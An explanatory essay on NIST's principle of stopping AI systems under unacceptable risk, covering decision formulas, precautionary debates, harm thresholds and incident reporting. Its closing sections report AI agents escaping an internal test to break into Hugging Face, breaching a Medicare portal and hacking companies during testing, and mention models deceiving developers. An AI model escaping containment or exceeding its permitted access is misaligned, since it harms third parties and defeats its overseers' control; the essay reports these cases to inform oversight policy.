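# When to Halt an AI System: The Principle of Stopping Use Under Severe Harm or Catastrophic Risk

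## What the stop-use principle says

Under the stop-use principle, people should stop developing and using an AI system when its risk is unacceptable, and resume only when they can manage that risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, set out this rule in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, under a mandate from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

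The rule is a single sentence in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first section. If an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", its "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" and not resume "until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples of such cases: when "significant negative impacts are imminent", when "severe harms are actually occurring", and when "catastrophic risks are present".

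The stop-use principle comes from a passage on setting priorities. NIST begins the passage by warning that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures are unavoidable and trying to prevent them all wastes scarce resources. Under this approach, most systems keep running with more or less attention, and stopping use is the most extreme response.

### Terms and an example

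Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a software tool to sort arriving patients into urgent and non-urgent queues based on their symptoms and vital signs. After an update, the tool starts putting some patients with sepsis or heart attacks in the non-urgent queue. The company that built the tool is its developer, and the hospital that uses it is its deployer.

Harm is damage that has happened to people, property, rights or the environment, such as a patient dying while waiting. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its size, so the tool poses a risk even on a day when no patient is harmed. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a safeguard, such as having a nurse recheck the non-urgent queue every half hour. Risk tolerance is how much risk the hospital will accept to achieve its aim of shorter waits.

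The sentence applies equally to such a tool and to the most advanced chatbot, because the definition of an AI system in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) includes any engineered or machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The test is whether the risk is "unacceptable". The three cases follow the words "such as", so they are examples, not a complete list. A hospital could find a tool's risk unacceptable even if no death is imminent and no catastrophe is expected.

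NIST does not say how soon harm must be expected to count as "imminent". Whether the limit is an hour or a month determines if the hospital withdraws the tool tonight or waits for the next update. Showing that harm is "actually occurring" requires a record of events rather than a forecast. Taken literally, the sentence requires a stop when significant harm is about to happen, but not when it is already happening, unless the harm is also severe. NIST probably did not intend that result, and an organisation that adopts the sentence would do better to use the same adjective in both cases.

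A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, and it can be "present" even when no harmful event has occurred or is approaching. The sentence sets no threshold for how likely the catastrophe must be. If a one-in-a-billion chance of mass deaths were enough, a great many systems would have to stop, but if the catastrophe had to be probable, this case would add little to the one about imminent impacts. A workable threshold lies somewhere between, and whoever applies the sentence has to choose it.

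The words "in a safe manner" are there because switching a system off can hurt people. If the hospital switches off its tool at night with no nurse on shift to sort arrivals, everyone waits longer, including patients whose emergencies the tool would have caught. The principle also calls for stopping both "development and deployment", which in this example involves two organisations. The hospital can stop using the tool immediately, but only the company can stop supplying it to other hospitals or building its successor.

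The word "until" makes the stop conditional. The condition is loose because NIST asks only that the risks "can be" sufficiently managed, so an organisation could present a credible plan and restart before carrying it out.

### What changed from the second draft

NIST developed the framework through a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts for public comment. The second draft's version of the sentence appears in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter in which five researchers urged NIST to keep it. NIST kept the sentence with several edits.

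The draft covered "some cases" in which a system "presents the highest risk", and listed three conditions without "such as", as if they defined "highest". Taken by itself, "highest" is a ranking, and every organisation has a riskiest system, even if all its systems are harmless. A company whose systems were all dangerous could stop the worst and keep running the rest. "Unacceptable", which replaced it, measures a system against a limit, so it can apply to every system an organisation runs, or to none. A stop rule ought to work this way, although whoever sets the limit then decides what counts as unacceptable. Dropping "some" also helped, because under the draft an organisation could agree that severe harm was occurring and still maintain that this was not one of the cases for stopping.

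Other edits weakened the sentence. In the draft, any imminent negative impact was enough, however small, and NIST sensibly added "significant". NIST also replaced "mitigated" with "managed", which is more troubling. Mitigating a risk means lowering it, but managing it can mean other things. Elsewhere in the same draft, as the UC Berkeley researchers quote it, NIST listed mitigating, transferring, sharing, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk. A company that bought insurance, or recorded its board's acceptance of the danger, might then claim to have managed the risk without making anyone safer. The word "sufficiently" offers some protection against that reading, though NIST does not explain how much is sufficient.

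The letter also pointed to an existing NIST scale. SP 800-30, NIST's guide to information security risk assessment, contains criteria for rating an expected impact as a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. NIST kept the word "catastrophic" in the published sentence but attached no scale to it.

In July 2024 NIST published a companion profile for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The profile repeats the three cases, but replaces catastrophic risks that are present with "large-scale risks could occur". This seems to lower the threshold for both size and likelihood, but the profile recommends a milder action, which is for organisations to re-evaluate their risk tolerance to account for such cases. The next item on the list is more practical. It recommends devising a plan to halt development "or" deployment of a system that poses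 unacceptable risk, so an organisation can plan to stop one while the other continues.

### What NIST leaves open

Following the sentence is voluntary, as is following the rest of the framework, according to the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Any binding duty to stop has to come from law.

NIST also doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. It directs organisations to the limits already set by law, their profession or their sector, and asks them to define a reasonable tolerance where no such limits exist. There is a fair case for this, since an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender would be intolerable in a triage tool. But two hospitals with the same tool and the same record of errors could reach opposite decisions, and both could truthfully claim to be following the framework.

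The sentence does not define "severe" or "catastrophic". The closest guidance is in the framework's passage on safety, where NIST (2023) gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. By that standard, the triage tool would be among the most urgent cases. The same passage recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their expected behaviour. It also advises people working on AI safety to learn from transportation and healthcare, which have long experience of stopping unsafe activities.

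NIST also does not say who should decide to stop using a system. The sentence just before the stop-use sentence is about risks that "the organization determines to be highest", which suggests that each organisation judges its own systems. But NIST also observes that developers often do not know how others will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise risks specific to their own use. The hospital sees the missed heart attacks and the company knows what the update changed, so neither may have enough information to act alone. In November 2026, more than three years after the framework's release, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

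The principle also leaves a gap when the risk is uncertain. NIST correctly notes that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not make the risk either high or low, but this gives no guidance on what to do in the meantime. A follower of the precautionary principle, roughly the view that uncertainty about a grave danger is no excuse for inaction, would stop using the system, while others would keep using it and continue to measure the risk.

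### The revision of the framework

NIST is now rewriting the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a NIST notice above the executive summary. The stop-use sentence concerns none of these subjects, so the instruction is no reason to cut it. In August 2026 the sentence was still on NIST's website, under a banner about a revision in progress. It is uncertain whether the next version will include it.

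According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", but the change leaves legal definitions as they were for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Newer voluntary guidance on AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), also applies the idea of stopping first and checking before a restart.

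### Halts, delays, restrictions, rollbacks and bans

A halt stops an ongoing activity, such as training a model, testing it, using it inside the company or offering it to the public. Each of these can stop while the others continue, so an announcement that a company has halted a model is unclear unless the company specifies which activity has stopped.

A delay postpones something that has not begun. The hospital could put off installing the tool until it has seen more test results, and NIST's 2024 profile provides for this with minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" decisions before deployment. A restriction lets the activity continue in a narrower form. The hospital might keep the tool for adults and have nurses sort all the children. A rollback returns the hospital to an earlier version, such as last month's software. It works only if the older version was safe, but if the fault arrived with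 the update, a rollback may be the best first move because it takes the faulty version out of use without leaving the department short of help.

NIST's word "until" implies a condition for restarting, which suggests a pause rather than a permanent ban. However, a system would stay stopped permanently if nobody ever learned to manage its risk.

### The five parts of a usable stop rule

To act on the principle, a person on duty needs to know the threshold that triggers a stop, the evidence needed to conclude that the system has crossed it, who decides, exactly what stops, and what someone must show before it restarts. The table compares NIST's sentence with a rule the hospital might write, whose figures are invented.

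| Part | In NIST's sentence | In the hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Unacceptable risk, with three examples | The tool misses more than 5% of emergencies, the rate for the department's own nurses |
| Standard of evidence | None | Seven or more misses among the month's 60 emergencies, on a doctor's review of the records |
| Decider | None named | The senior emergency doctor on duty, who needs nobody's approval |
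| Scope of the halt | Development and deployment | All use of the tool in the department; nurses sort patients by hand |
| Restart condition | Risks "can be sufficiently managed" | A corrected version runs for three months alongside the nurses, with no effect on care, and misses no more than they do |

The hospital bases its threshold on the nurses' performance because they would take over if it stopped using the tool. NIST recommends such a human baseline for systems that replace or assist human work, but concedes that one is hard to construct because people and machines do the same task differently. The scope is limited to the hospital's own use of the tool. The hospital can warn the developer, but it has no authority to stop other hospitals from using the tool. The restart condition requires the corrected version's error rate to be measured on real arrivals, so a promise from the developer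 that it has fixed the fault would not be enough.

People most easily forget the standard of evidence. A 5% threshold is incomplete without one because the hospital never observes the tool's true error rate, only a month's worth of cases. Suppose the hospital halts the tool after seven misses in a month of 60 emergencies. A tool as good as the nurses would miss three on average, but by chance it would miss seven or more in about 3 months out of 100 and be halted needlessly. A tool twice as bad, missing 10%, would stay below seven misses in about 61 months out of 100, and patients would continue to be harmed. Lowering the trigger to five misses would reduce those undetected months from 61 to about 27 in 100, but raise needless stops from 3 to about 18. With only 60 cases a month, no trigger eliminates both errors, so the hospital has to decide which it would rather make.

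## Weighing a needless stop against a late one

Which trigger the hospital should choose depends on how much harm each error does. If the tool is as good as the nurses, lowering the trigger from seven misses to five adds about 15 needless stops per 100 months. If the tool is twice as bad, the lower trigger prevents about 34 late stops per 100 months. If the tool is bad in one month out of ten, the lower trigger is better as long as a late stop does more than about four times as much harm as a needless one. That seems likely when a late stop means missed heart attacks and a needless one means longer waits, although long waits in an emergency department can also kill people.

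### The cost-of-error formula

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the chance that a system will cause some harm if it keeps running through the period of a proposed halt, H the size of that harm, e the share of it that halting would avert, and C the loss that halting would cause. H and C can be measured in money or any other unit they share, such as years of healthy life.

If the system keeps running, the expected loss is p × H. If people halt it, they pay C for certain and still expect to lose the part of the harm that the halt does not avert, which is (1 − e) × p × H. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when

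C + (1 − e) × p × H < p × H

which simplifies to

p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the threshold: halt when p is greater than C / (e × H).

Suppose a company is deciding whether to withdraw a model from public use for a month. The halt would cost $30 million. The harm the company fears would cost $5 billion, and halting would avert 60% of it, or $3 billion. The threshold for halting is therefore a 1% chance of harm ($30 million divided by $3 billion). If the chance is 2%, the halt averts an expected $60 million of harm at a cost of $30 million.

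With a threshold this low, most justified halts will turn out to have been needless. A needless stop wastes $30 million. A late stop costs $2.97 billion, which is the $3 billion a halt would have averted minus the $30 million it would have cost. The late stop is 99 times as expensive, so a company can afford up to 99 needless stops for each one that averts the harm. To show that a halt was a mistake, a critic would have to show that p was below the threshold given what the company knew at the time, not just that the system turned out to be harmless.

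The threshold also depends heavily on e. If rivals offer similar models, someone who wants to misuse the withdrawn model can switch to one of those, and most of the harm happens anyway. If e falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 6%. The argument from competition, that a company achieves little by halting alone, relies on this effect. But a 10% chance of harm still exceeds the 6% threshold, so the company should halt even if it does so alone.

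C should include any harm that the halt itself does, such as the illnesses that a vaccine would have prevented during a pause. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the $5 billion harm and counts only its own losses, its threshold rises from 1% to 10%, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

### What the formula leaves out

Adding up losses doesn't show who bears them. In the example, the company and its customers save $30 million by avoiding a halt, but the harm may fall on people who have never used the model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises such sums for ignoring who loses and who benefits, and whether people accepted a risk or had it imposed on them. Counting harm to bystanders twice would halve the threshold, but it would not make up for their lack of consent.

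Some harms may also violate rights that nobody should trade for money. The same article describes political theorist Simon Caney's argument about climate change that if one course of action could plausibly violate human rights and another would not, people must take the second, however unlikely the violation is. In the formula, this means setting p at 100% for any plausible violation. The argument is persuasive when halting endangers nobody's rights, but it is less helpful for a medical system that patients depend on to stay alive.

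The probability p is also often unknown. Suppose half of a company's experts put it at 0.1% and the other half at 5%. If the company trusts both groups equally, it can use the average, 2.55%, and halt. But it may have no good reason for that weighting or any other. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, describes one response, ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Here the company would use 5%.

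Two other decision rules do not use p. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. In the example, the worst case costs $2.03 billion with a halt and $5 billion without one, so this rule favours halting. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. A needless stop would cost the company $30 million more than continuing, while a late stop would cost $2.97 billion more than an earlier one, so this rule also favours halting.

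These rules remove the need to estimate p only by fixing it in advance. In this example, maximin always gives the same answer as the formula with p at 100%, and minimax regret gives the same answer as the formula with p at 50%. Either rule would halt a system over a one-in-a-billion danger unless someone first set a minimum level of plausibility. Maximin also depends on what e means. If halting has a 60% chance of averting all the harm, instead of being certain to avert 60% of it, the worst case with a halt is the full $5 billion plus the $30 million spent on halting. Maximin would then favour leaving the system running.

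The formula does help determine how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a halt, which NIST leaves open. With the same C and e, a one-in-a-billion chance would justify the $30 million halt only if the harm exceeded $50 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. But anyone who considers human extinction infinitely bad would have to halt at any probability above zero, so the formula gives them no usable threshold.

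### The value of waiting for information

The formula also treats the decision as final, but some choices can be reversed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for land that people could either develop or preserve. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. Development is irreversible, and nobody knows its future benefits until the second period begins. Developing the land in the first period therefore gives up the chance to decide after learning more.

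A company faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because it cannot recall them once others have copies. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $100 million, with a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and causes $5 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $50 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But suppose waiting a month would reduce the benefits to $70 million and allow tests that show whether the model is dangerous. The company would publish only a safe model, so waiting would be worth 99% of $70 million, or $69.3 million. Without the tests, waiting would be worth only $20 million, and the company would do better to publish at once.

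The $49.3 million difference between waiting with the tests and waiting without them is the quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's name for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. If R is the return from publishing next month, and not publishing returns zero, its formula is

E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the tests, and the second is the best average result of choosing before them. The difference is never negative, and Fisher shows that it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

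This reasoning usually favours halting a running system, because a company can restart a model but cannot bring back people the model has killed. The case is weaker if the halt also does permanent damage, or if nobody learns anything from it. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, delay gains nothing when further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. The OECD also notes that damage can build up while a decision is put off, as with delays in controlling global warming. A company that studies a dangerous model while leaving it in public use runs the same risk.

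*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But some faults in AI systems appear only in use, so a complete halt can cut off the evidence needed to judge them. The hospital avoids this by running the corrected tool alongside the nurses without letting it affect care.

There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. An organisation deciding whether to halt a system should probably improve its estimates of p and H before trying to estimate the value of waiting.

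### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The standard example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government can accept this rule and still do nothing for some other reason.

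*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) defines the strong form of the precautionary principle as a duty to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, is less strict. It calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein also quotes a "prohibitory" version described by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, under which the authorities ban an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

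Sunstein accepts the weak form, calling it a truism that is still useful against people who demand proof of harm before acting. He objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In the hospital, the strong form would forbid both using the triage tool, because it might miss a heart attack, and withdrawing it, because patients might die in a longer queue. Sunstein argues that people overlook this contradiction because they concentrate on one danger at a time. In the formula, this would mean counting H in full while leaving deaths caused by the halt out of C.

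Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends even the strong form as a way of making firms research their products' risks before harm occurs. On this reading, firms need not eliminate all risk. That answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide how much proof of safety is enough.

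Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing on climate change, limits the principle to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face some possible outcomes that are unacceptable. When all three hold, Gardiner recommends maximin. This avoids Sunstein's contradiction when precaution means giving up little and has no unacceptable outcome of its own. Delaying a slightly better chatbot by a month might qualify, but withdrawing a system that diagnoses cancer probably would not, because its users care a great deal about the benefits.

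Another philosopher, Steel, objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases, in which many other decision rules would give the same answer. Steel instead requires a precaution to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also count against it. Suppose the hospital's rule is to stop any activity that might kill patients. Withdrawing the tool at night with no nurse to sort arrivals might also kill patients, so it fails the test. Calling in a nurse before withdrawing the tool could pass. The efficient precaution is the least burdensome one that passes, which might be a rollback.

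Steel's test prevents the paralysis that Sunstein describes, but the hospital still has to judge how strong the evidence of danger must be before the rule applies. A small change in that standard can change which precautions pass the test.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also examined which error has been more common. In past disputes over health and the environment, delay often led to serious and lasting harm. In many supposed cases of excessive precaution, the authorities had imposed no regulation or only mild measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is a good reason to worry more about late stops than needless ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because halting a widely used system could cost far more than adding a label.

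### The three conditions in NIST's sentence

When severe harm is occurring, the stop-use principle is closest to the weak form. It is clear that people are being hurt, but there may be doubt about whether the system is responsible. Under the Rio wording, a developer could not use that doubt as a reason to wait. NIST goes further than Rio by specifying a halt as the response and not limiting it to cases where halting is cost-effective.

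The condition about imminent harm is closer to Wingspread's call for precautions before science has fully established cause and effect. NIST's word "significant" also sets a lower bar than Rio's "serious or irreversible". Since "imminent" excludes remote dangers, p will usually be high, and the formula will often favour a halt too. The condition and the formula can disagree when the harm is modest. If halting costs $30 million and would avert 60% of a $40 million harm, the formula doesn't favour halting even if the harm is certain, because halting would avert only $24 million of harm.

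The condition about catastrophic risk most resembles the strong form, particularly Stewart's prohibitory version. NIST sets no minimum probability and does not mention the drawbacks of halting. Work stays stopped until the risk can be sufficiently managed, so in practice the developer bears the burden of proof. But "sufficiently managed" is a lower standard than "no appreciable risk", and the requirement to cease "in a safe manner" has some of the same effect as Steel's consistency test, because a halt that threatened a catastrophe would not be safe. Sunstein's objection remains a problem when halting and continuing both carry a catastrophic risk, as with a system that protects power grids from cyberattacks but that attackers could also turn against them. NIST's sentence does not settle such a case, so the people responsible would have to compare the likelihood and size of the harm under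 each choice.

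## Recognising severe harm that is occurring or imminent

Before an organisation can apply NIST's conditions about occurring and imminent harm, it has to define "severe" and "imminent" for its own system. It also needs to know how much harm, such as illness or financial loss, would occur without the system.

### What counts as severe

Lawmakers have already defined severe harm from AI for the separate purpose of deciding what companies must report. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or another listed harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly happen, which it calls a hazard. Near misses count as hazards.

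| | EU serious incident | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | OECD hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the harm | Has happened | Has happened | Has happened | Could plausibly happen |
| Health | Death or serious harm | Any injury or harm | Death or serious harm | Any injury or harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Any disruption |
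| Rights | Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Any violation, including of labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation | Any violation |
| Other | Serious harm to property or the environment | Any harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Any harm to property, communities or the environment |

The OECD's wording suits a stop rule better in some respects. It covers a "series of events", so many small harms can add up to a serious incident, and it includes harm from misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment, excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. This exclusion may be fair when assigning blame, but a hospital should stop using a tool if nurses keep misreading its confusing display, whoever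 is at fault.

The Commission's draft is more useful on health, where serious harm includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, and psychological illness that impairs daily life. One of its examples is a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, which leads a doctor to miss a condition. The hospital's triage tool made the same kind of error.

Neither definition works unchanged as a threshold for halting, because filing a report is far less disruptive than stopping a system. Under the Commission's draft, property damage can be serious if it makes the property unusable and exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Ruining one cheap phone might qualify, although a footnote says companies should also consider scale and monetary value. For infrastructure, the definitions are too strict. If a faulty system blacks out a city for a day and engineers then restore everything, the disruption is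 probably not "irreversible", but the operators should have halted the system during the blackout, before they knew whether the disruption could be reversed.

The number of harmful events to tolerate before stopping a system depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can refund customers after an error, but nobody can undo a death. A stop rule can therefore set a separate threshold for each level of harm. For example, a hospital might treat harm as severe if one patient suffers an avoidable death or permanent injury, or if 50 patients each suffer a few hours of needless pain.

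Neither definition mentions whether the victims consented to the risk. The EU AI Act defines informed consent, but only for people who take part in testing a system in real-world conditions. Consent can change how much risk is acceptable, though it doesn't make a death less severe. A patient who agreed to try an experimental tool has accepted some risk, unlike a patient who didn't know that software was sorting the queue. A lower trigger for halting is reasonable when the harm falls on people who never agreed, or on children, who may not understand what they are agreeing to.

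### What counts as imminent

Workplace safety law has a good definition of imminence. *Imminent Danger*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, defines a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. How soon the harm must be expected therefore depends on how quickly the authorities can respond.

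Whether harm from an AI system is imminent usually depends on how long the repair will take. A harm expected in ten days is imminent if the repair takes two weeks, but not if engineers can fix the fault this afternoon. Suppose a faulty system has a 0.5% chance of seriously injuring someone each day. The chance of an injury before the repair is about 7% if the repair takes two weeks, but only 0.02% if it takes an hour. An organisation could define severe harm as "imminent" when the chance of it occurring before the repair takes effect is above 1%. Under this definition, organisations that take longer to repair their systems have to halt them at a lower daily risk.

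OSHA also accepts that a health hazard can be an imminent danger when the illness comes later, as long as people are being exposed now. A chatbot that gradually worsens users' eating disorders would meet this test, even if the first hospital admission were months away.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 24 hours to alert an authority when they discover that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, doesn't specify how soon the harm must be expected to count as "imminent". A developer could use OSHA's test for imminent danger to decide.

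### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the level of harm an organisation uses for comparison. The hospital's nurses miss 5% of emergencies. Suppose the tool's previous version missed 3% and the latest version misses 4%. If the hospital saw patients in order of arrival, 12% of emergencies would wait dangerously long.

Halting the tool and returning the work to the nurses would raise misses from 4% to 5%, while rolling back to the previous version would cut them to 3%. The best baseline for a decision to halt is whatever would replace the system. During the day that is the nurses or the older software, but at night it may be the unsorted queue if no nurse is free.

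Human performance is therefore a fair baseline only if people would take over the work. A chatbot may handle a distressed user worse than a trained counsellor would, but that comparison is little help in deciding whether to halt the chatbot if the user has no counsellor. Comparing a system with nothing sets too low a standard, because a company could use that comparison to defend a harmful version when a safer one is available.

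The European Commission's test of causation instead compares the faulty system with one that works properly. A malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. By this test, the triage tool causes harm when it misses a heart attack, even one that a nurse would also have missed. This makes sense for finding faults, but a version that works properly isn't available to replace the faulty tool tonight.

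Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets a gradual rise in harm go unnoticed. Eight updates that each raised the rate of harm by 10% would more than double it, though no single update would look alarming. An organisation can guard against this by also comparing each version with a fixed baseline.

### Detecting a rise in severe events

Suppose a company's chatbot has a long record of 2 severe events per million sessions, such as users ending up in hospital after following its advice. After an update, the company finds 7 in the first million sessions. If the events are independent and the rate has not changed, the chance of seeing exactly k events is

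exp(−2) × 2^k / k!

where exp(−2) is about 0.135 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). The chances of 0 to 6 events add up to 99.55%, so luck alone would produce 7 or more about 0.45% of the time. This assumes that the company checks the count only once, since repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

The chance that the update is harmless also depends on how often updates go wrong, so it is not simply 0.45%. If one update in 100 triples the rate to 6 per million and the rest change nothing, only about 47% of counts of 7 or more will come from a bad update. When severe harm is at stake, a 47% chance may well be enough to justify a halt. A trigger of 7 would also miss the tripled rate in about 61% of million-session batches.

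The evidence is weaker if the company is unsure of its baseline. Suppose the figure of 2 per million comes from a single earlier batch of a million sessions. The company then has nine events across two batches of equal size. If the rate has not changed, each event is equally likely to fall in either batch, and the later batch would contain seven or more of the nine about 9% of the time, not 0.45%.

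Seeing no severe events can also be misleading. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the company would expect 3 events in 300,000 sessions but would see none about 5% of the time. Seeing none in 300,000 sessions therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n sessions without an event is roughly 3/n. Here the limit is five times the chatbot's old rate of 2 per million, so the company cannot yet conclude that the update is safe. It would need 1.5 million sessions without a severe event to rule out a rate above the old one.

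All these figures assume that the company finds every severe event. Suppose it hears of only one in ten, because most users never report what happened after they closed the chat. Even if 300,000 sessions produced no reports, the true rate could then be as high as 1 in 10,000. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in harm. If press coverage raised the share of events that users report from 10% to 35%, 20 events would produce 7 reports instead of 2, with no rise in harm. The company should therefore search for events in the same way before and after an update.

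Doubts about causation can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose doctors review the 7 events and decide that 3 had nothing to do with the chatbot. The remaining 4 look unremarkable against an expected 2, since chance alone would produce 4 or more about 14% of the time. But the expected 2 may also include unrelated events. If removing one lowers the expected number to 1, chance alone would produce 4 or more only about 2% of the time.

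Near misses can reveal a problem sooner than severe events because they are more common. If the rate of severe events doubles from 2 to 4 per million, a company will struggle to tell whether the rise is due to chance. If there are normally 100 near misses for every severe event, the same doubling raises near misses from 200 to 400 per million, which would almost never happen by chance. This works only if near misses and severe events rise together, which a company should check against its own records.

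### What incident reports can show

Public databases and official reporting schemes are much less useful for measuring how often harm occurs. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the organisation builds its AI Incidents Monitor from public sources. The monitor will therefore miss harm that nobody publicises. A rise in entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more press coverage.

The classifications also need checking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the monitor's entry on the resulting pause, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, both the summary and the explanation of the label are AI-generated. The explanation refers to "potential or realized harm" and concludes that the event is an incident, but under the OECD's definitions potential harm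 is only a hazard. The label may still be right, because the breach did real harm to Hugging Face, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out.

Official schemes for reporting AI incidents are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had made reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since introduced its own scheme, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that all three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers in a way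 that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach may count as an incident under one reporting scheme but not another. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report it in the EU. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) considers that unclear, because the breach caused none of the harms listed in the Act, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. Since a breach like this can go unreported under such rules, an absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

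Late disclosure also makes recent counts unreliable. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Anyone who counted public incidents in the weeks after those breaches would have missed them.

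California's scheme will not fill these gaps soon. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not include the number of people using the model, so even a complete set of reports would not be enough to calculate an incident rate.

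Reports are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens. GovAI notes that voluntary investigations of some recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, identified specific changes that would make AI systems safer. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### When one event is enough

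An organisation should halt an AI system after a single severe event if the event would be very unlikely without a fault in the system and the same fault could do severe harm again. Suppose a hospital expects to lose its patient records by accident once in 100 years. If an AI agent deletes them in its first year, a fault in the agent is a more likely explanation than coincidence, and the agent's logs may show which it was. Other copies of the agent probably share the fault, whereas one nurse's mistake is much weaker evidence of what other nurses will do.

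A single harmful event is harder to interpret when similar events are common without the system. If 10 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, about 100 of a chatbot's million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A single death among its users therefore doesn't show that the chatbot is dangerous. But the company may be able to read the conversations, and if the chatbot encouraged someone to die, that one case is enough to reveal a dangerous fault, even if nobody can prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

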